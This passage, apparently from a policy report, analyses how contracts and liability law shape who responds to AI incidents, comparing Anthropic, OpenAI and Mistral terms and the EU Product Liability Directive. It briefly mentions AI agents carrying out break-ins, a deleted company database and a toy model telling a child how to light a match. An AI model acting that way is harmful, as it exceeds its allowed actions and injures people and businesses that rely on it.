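Between the EU and the rest of the world, most cooperation on AI incidents is voluntary. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing an AI incident. If Belgium and South Korea both used it, their officials could compare two reports and might see that the same model was involved. But no country has to adopt the framework, and it does not oblige an authority that receives a report to send it abroad. (The OECD also runs a separate scheme in which AI companies volunteer information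 about how they manage risks. It is easy to confuse the two.)

The AI Act does not require the EU to warn foreign authorities about every faulty model either. If the Belgian authority found that version 12 marked down foreign diplomas, an employer in Seoul using the same version might first learn of it from the news.

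## Do contracts and liability law change who responds?

Standard contracts rarely require a model provider to respond to a failure, and they limit what it pays if it fails to. Liability law puts more pressure on companies, but mainly when a product injures somebody or damages private property. In the Belgian case, the rejected applicants would normally claim against the employer, which cannot repair the model.

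### What the standard terms promise

The Dutch company probably accepted its supplier's standard terms online. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the equivalent documents from OpenAI and the French company Mistral set out what such a customer gets. The table uses OpenAI's May 2025 agreement. A newer version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms. A summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* lists the same 12-month limit on liability and compulsory arbitration.

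| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning of faults or changes in a model** | None promised in the main terms | Notice if an update materially reduces what the service can do | Notice of substantial changes to the documentation for companies that build on its models |
| **Help after a failure** | None promised in the main terms | No promise to correct defects | Answers to precise requests for information, normally within 14 days |
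| **Reasons for suspending a customer** | Include a risk to the service, a breach of the rules or a material rise in costs | A legal requirement, a breach of the rules or a credible risk of harm | Include a breach of the rules or a risk of harm (for customers who use a cloud company) |
| **Lawsuits it will cover for the customer** | Intellectual property only | Intellectual property only | Intellectual property only |
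| **Most it will normally pay** | The customer's fees for the past 12 months | The same | The same |
| **Law for EU customers** | Irish, with arbitration in Dublin | Irish, with arbitration | French, with courts in Paris |

OpenAI's promise to notify customers would help little after the diploma fault. The tool still ranks every CV, so OpenAI could argue that the service can do as much as before. A customer that is notified has five business days to decide whether to leave, and must then give 30 days' notice.

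The companies promise more when personal data leaks. In its data processing terms, OpenAI (2025) promises to tell customers about a personal data breach "without undue delay". EU data protection law requires this of any company that processes data for another. The Dutch company would therefore be told if the applicants' CVs leaked, but it has no similar promise for CVs that the model misjudges. A legal duty to warn customers about faulty models would probably be added to the standard terms just as quickly.

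The contracts can also make the customer pay for the provider's defence. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a customer must cover other people's claims against OpenAI that are connected to the customer's application, and the 12-month limit does not apply to this obligation. If a rejected applicant sued OpenAI over the Dutch tool, the Dutch company could have to pay, even if an OpenAI update had caused the rejection. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also make customers responsible for supervising OpenAI's agents and for what those agents do on their behalf.

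A contract dispute with the model's provider would take too long to help during an incident. Anthropic's terms require up to 45 days of informal talks before arbitration, compared with the AI Act's usual reporting limit of 15 days, although either side can seek an urgent court order in the meantime. OpenAI's 2025 agreement requires 60 days of talks.

### Mistral's 48-hour rule

Mistral's contracts address the AI Act in more detail than those of the other two. Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025) require a customer to tell Mistral about a serious incident within 48 hours of becoming aware of it, and the rule was still there in September 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Additional Product Terms*. The rule helps Mistral meet its own reporting duties for its most capable models, but Mistral does not promise to warn customers about incidents elsewhere. Mistral also has 14 days to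 answer questions, so a company that asked on the first day of a 15-day reporting period might get the answer only a day before its deadline.

The 2025 terms also forbid customers from reporting a serious incident "regarding a Mistral AI Product" to an authority unless AI law requires it. Once Article 73 binds a recruitment company, its legal duty to report will override this ban. Until December 2027, almost no recruitment company has that duty, so the clause, read literally, stops nearly all of them from reporting voluntarily. Mistral may want authorities to receive one complete report instead of several partial ones. It could achieve that by requiring customers to send it a copy of any report, without keeping anything from the authorities.

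Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026) require customers who rent a Mistral model through a cloud company to take every support request to that company. Mistral sees their data only if the cloud company passes it on in a request. Customers get at least six months' notice before Mistral discontinues a product, which is enough time to test a replacement.

### Why a small customer can rarely negotiate

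If the Dutch company pays €3,000 a month for the model, its supplier's maximum liability is €36,000. A few days of legal work could use up a good part of the supplier's profit on the account. Special promises are also awkward to keep, because if thousands of customers each had their own notice period, the supplier would need to check every contract before each update.

Large customers have more room to set their own terms. A signed order form overrides the rest of OpenAI's 2025 agreement, so a bank can put its own conditions there. The agreement voids any conditions that a small company adds to its purchase order.

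The supplier can also change the terms later. Until September 2026, Mistral's customers could object to a material change and keep the old terms for up to a year. According to ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Commercial Terms*, they now must accept most changes or stop using the service.

The Belgian employer has no contract with the US company, and OpenAI's agreement expressly gives outsiders no rights. The employer's best chance of getting a response is with the Dutch company, which may get a noticeable share of its revenue from one employer.

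### Clauses for public buyers, and one for incidents

Public bodies can start from better terms, because a group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission has published model clauses for buying AI, which it updated in March 2025. There is a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The three companies' standard terms offer nothing comparable to the full version, under which a public body can require its supplier to keep logs, correct a system that no longer meets the requirements, accept audits and help explain individual decisions.

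The clauses are voluntary, leave liability and governing law to the main contract, and bind only the company that sells the system. If a Belgian city bought the recruitment tool on these terms, the Dutch company would have to give the city explanations that it might be unable to get from the US company. The Dutch company would need matching promises from that supplier, such as the written agreement that Article 25(4) of the AI Act will require.

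A private employer can copy the clauses and add one for incidents. For the recruitment tool, a useful incident clause between the Dutch and US companies would cover these points:

- A fault counts as an incident when an agreed test fails, for example when matched CVs differ by more than two points on average. Nobody has to prove a breach of the law first.
- Each company names a contact who answers within four hours, including at weekends.
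- The US company announces updates 14 days ahead and keeps the previous version available for 90 days.
- Once either company reports an incident, both keep their logs and model versions until they agree that the investigation is over.
- The US company sends what it knows within five days, so that the Dutch company can use it in its report.
- The Dutch company can stop using the model without paying for the time it is off.
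- Either company may inform authorities and the people affected, and neither may treat an early warning as an admission of liability.

The figures are only suggestions. If a small company can get just one of these points, access to the previous version is probably the most valuable, because it lets the company limit the harm and investigate the cause. Some suppliers already give all customers this access by letting them pin a version, so choosing one of those suppliers may achieve more than asking another for special terms.

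### The new Product Liability Directive

A contract binds only those who agreed to it, but product liability law lets an injured person claim compensation from a manufacturer they have never dealt with. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers older products. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

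The new directive treats software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. It therefore covers models accessed through an API, which the Cyber Resilience Act generally does not. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone develops or supplies it as part of a commercial activity.

Suppose a talking toy made in Singapore, like the Kumma bear, goes on sale in the EU in 2027. It runs on a US company's model and tells a child how to light a match. The child follows the advice and is burned.

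The parents could claim against the toymaker, and also against the US company if its model was a defective component. A component can be a digital service that the product needs to work. The US company has a defence if the toymaker's design caused the defect, and it would probably argue that nobody should put a model meant for adults into a toy for three-year-olds. If both companies are liable, the parents can demand the full amount from either and leave the companies to divide it between them. A clause in the toymaker's terms cannot take this right away.

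Liability no longer depends only on a product's condition when it was sold. Courts also consider its ability to keep learning after release, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out. A manufacturer remains responsible for defects caused by updates under its control, or by its failure to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. A toymaker that lets its supplier update the model automatically has presumably accepted those updates as its own. That responsibility gives the toymaker a financial reason to repair faults promptly, since each new injury can bring another claim.

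The parents are unlikely to know what changed in the model. Once they present enough evidence to make their claim plausible, a court can order a company they are suing to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. But the order covers only evidence the company has, so a company with no other duty to keep logs might keep fewer of them.

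When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the parents can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither, they can claim against the company that stores and ships the toy in the EU. A shop that sold the toy becomes liable if it cannot name one of these companies, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. These rules work well for a toy in a warehouse, but software that reaches customers only over the internet may have no importer or warehouse. If its maker has no representative either, the injured person has to pursue a company abroad.

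### Why the rejected applicants cannot use it

| Harm | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to property, unless people use it only for work | Yes, but not damage to the defective product itself |
| Loss or corruption of data that people do not use for work | Yes |
| Discrimination | Not by itself |
| Purely financial loss, such as lost wages | Not by itself |
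| Any loss suffered by a company | No |

The recruitment failure therefore falls outside the directive, even if the tool goes on sale in 2028. An applicant who developed diagnosed depression might try to claim, but would have to show that a defect in the tool caused it. PocketOS could not have claimed under the directive for its deleted database either, because it is a company and the data was for business use.

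The applicants would rely mainly on anti-discrimination law, which applies to the employer. Once they present facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. If it has to pay compensation, it might try to recover the money from the Dutch company, which might in turn try to recover it from the US company, whose liability is capped at 12 months' fees. The US company, which made the change, could therefore end up paying the least.

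### The proposal that the EU withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped the applicants more. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had led to what the system did. Because the proposal relied on each country's rules on fault, it was not limited to physical harm. The Commission used discrimination in recruitment as an example.

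The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 revived the argument. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Commission Executive Vice President Henna Virkkunen repeatedly said in Dublin in October that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. Members of the European Parliament including Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss see gaps in the law. In the same interview, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute summed up their concern by saying that people and European businesses are not fully protected when large AI companies' experiments cause harm.

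Virkkunen's answer covers only part of the problem. The AI Act lets authorities order repairs and impose fines, but fines go to the state and do not compensate an applicant who lost an interview.

### Washington would rather rely on liability

In the United States, the Trump administration has argued for liability as an alternative to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, who used to lead AI policy at the White House, say existing liability law would work better, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). On 9 October the administration's AI task force declared that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy the harm, and it threatened unspecified consequences.

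Few precedents support such a threat. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law might not be strong enough, and that it is unsettled whether a model's developer or its user is responsible. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), it is also an open question whether companies should pay for any harm their agents cause or only when they failed to take reasonable precautions.

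Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026), but they can still argue that one of the other companies was at fault.

The American case *Mobley v. Workday* resembles the Belgian one. A job applicant sued the maker of screening software that employers use. Blycha and colleagues note that in July 2024 a federal court in California allowed a claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent to proceed. The court did not decide at that stage whether Workday had discriminated. If the agency argument succeeds, a company in the Dutch company's position could have to answer to applicants directly, but the argument does not obviously extend to the model's supplier.

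### Should the model provider pay more?

One argument for making providers pay is that they control the model. If the US company's contracts limit its losses to a year's fees, it has little financial reason to test how an update affects job applicants. Britain has already shifted liability this way for self-driving vehicles. According to the think tank interface, its Automated Vehicles Act moves responsibility from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle is sufficiently autonomous.

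Unlike a carmaker, the maker of a general-purpose model doesn't know where customers will use it. The employer chose to let software judge people, and it could have kept a recruiter to read every tenth rejected CV. A provider liable for every use might ban the use of its model for recruitment or charge prices that small companies cannot afford. In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. Otherwise, companies could escape responsibility by replacing their staff with software.

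Schneier's argument is convincing as far as the applicants are concerned. They should not have to work out which of three companies made the mistake, and the employer is the one they know. But that does not mean the employer should ultimately bear the cost. It accepted the risk of using a tool it had presumably tried out, but not the risk that a company it had never dealt with would change the tool overnight without notice.

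It would be fairer for the employer to compensate the applicants and then be able to recover the cost from whoever had introduced the fault. The Dutch company would pay if it had written a bad instruction, and the US company would pay if it had changed the model without warning. The US company's contract could not limit that payment to a year's fees. It could avoid much of this liability by announcing updates and keeping old versions available, which are the measures customers most need.

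Existing law may partly settle who is liable. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects claims that vendors failed to warn deployers about foreseeable risks (*Agentic AI Part II*). *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) finds that AI largely fits traditional law. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Herbosch favours targeted changes over a complete overhaul and thinks the special problems are limited to complex systems and systems that benefit third parties. A deployment involving three companies and an overnight update would seem to count as a complex system.

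### Google's AI summaries

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries that appear above its search results. Google had argued that users could check the information themselves and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both arguments and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities", in the translation Schneier quotes.

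Model providers' contracts rely on a similar argument, since they make the customer responsible for checking the output. That argument can still work between two companies that agreed to it, but after this ruling it looks weak against someone who never signed the contract, such as a person whom a summary falsely accuses of a crime. The Belgian employer probably could not defend itself by arguing that rejected applicants should have checked the tool's reasoning.

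The ruling does not settle who pays within a supply chain, because Google made both the model and the product. The court's reasoning places liability on the company that presents the answer as its own, which in other cases will often be the deployer or the system provider. Courts in other countries don't have to follow the ruling, and Schneier was cautious about whether it would stand.

If it stands, Google will have to correct far more than the statements people complain about. Schneier calculates that the summaries contain about 16,000 errors a second, based on an error rate of 10% and more than 5 trillion searches a year. That assumes a summary for every search, so the real number is lower, but still too high for Google to correct the errors one by one. It would have to improve the system or show fewer summaries.

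### Sooner, or less?

The threat of having to pay damages probably makes companies stop and repair a failure sooner. Each day that a known fault continues, more people can claim damages, and a company that knew and did nothing will look worse in court. This incentive is strong for the maker of a toy that injures children, but much weaker for a model provider whose contract limits its losses and whose customers' customers cannot sue it.

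The same threat probably makes companies explain less. Claimants can use a frank account of what went wrong to work out where to look, so lawyers will want to read it before the company publishes it. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, may strengthen that caution. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and, as Blycha and colleagues report, that its public statements about safety were misleading. Lawyers for other companies could conclude that their clients should make fewer such statements.

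No one has measured either effect well for AI. Companies mention very few AI incidents in their filings with the US securities regulator, but the filings don't show whether fear of lawsuits is the reason. Deloitte Australia's silence about whether a model had invented its references is consistent with that explanation, but a single case is weak evidence.

Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by protecting prompt warnings and penalizing delay. If a company promptly told its customers about a fault, claimants could not use the notice itself as an admission of liability, although the company would still have to pay for harm they proved by other means. A company that knew about a fault and kept quiet would pay more for everyone harmed after it found out. The US company would then have a financial reason to tell the Dutch company about the diploma fault on the day it confirmed it.
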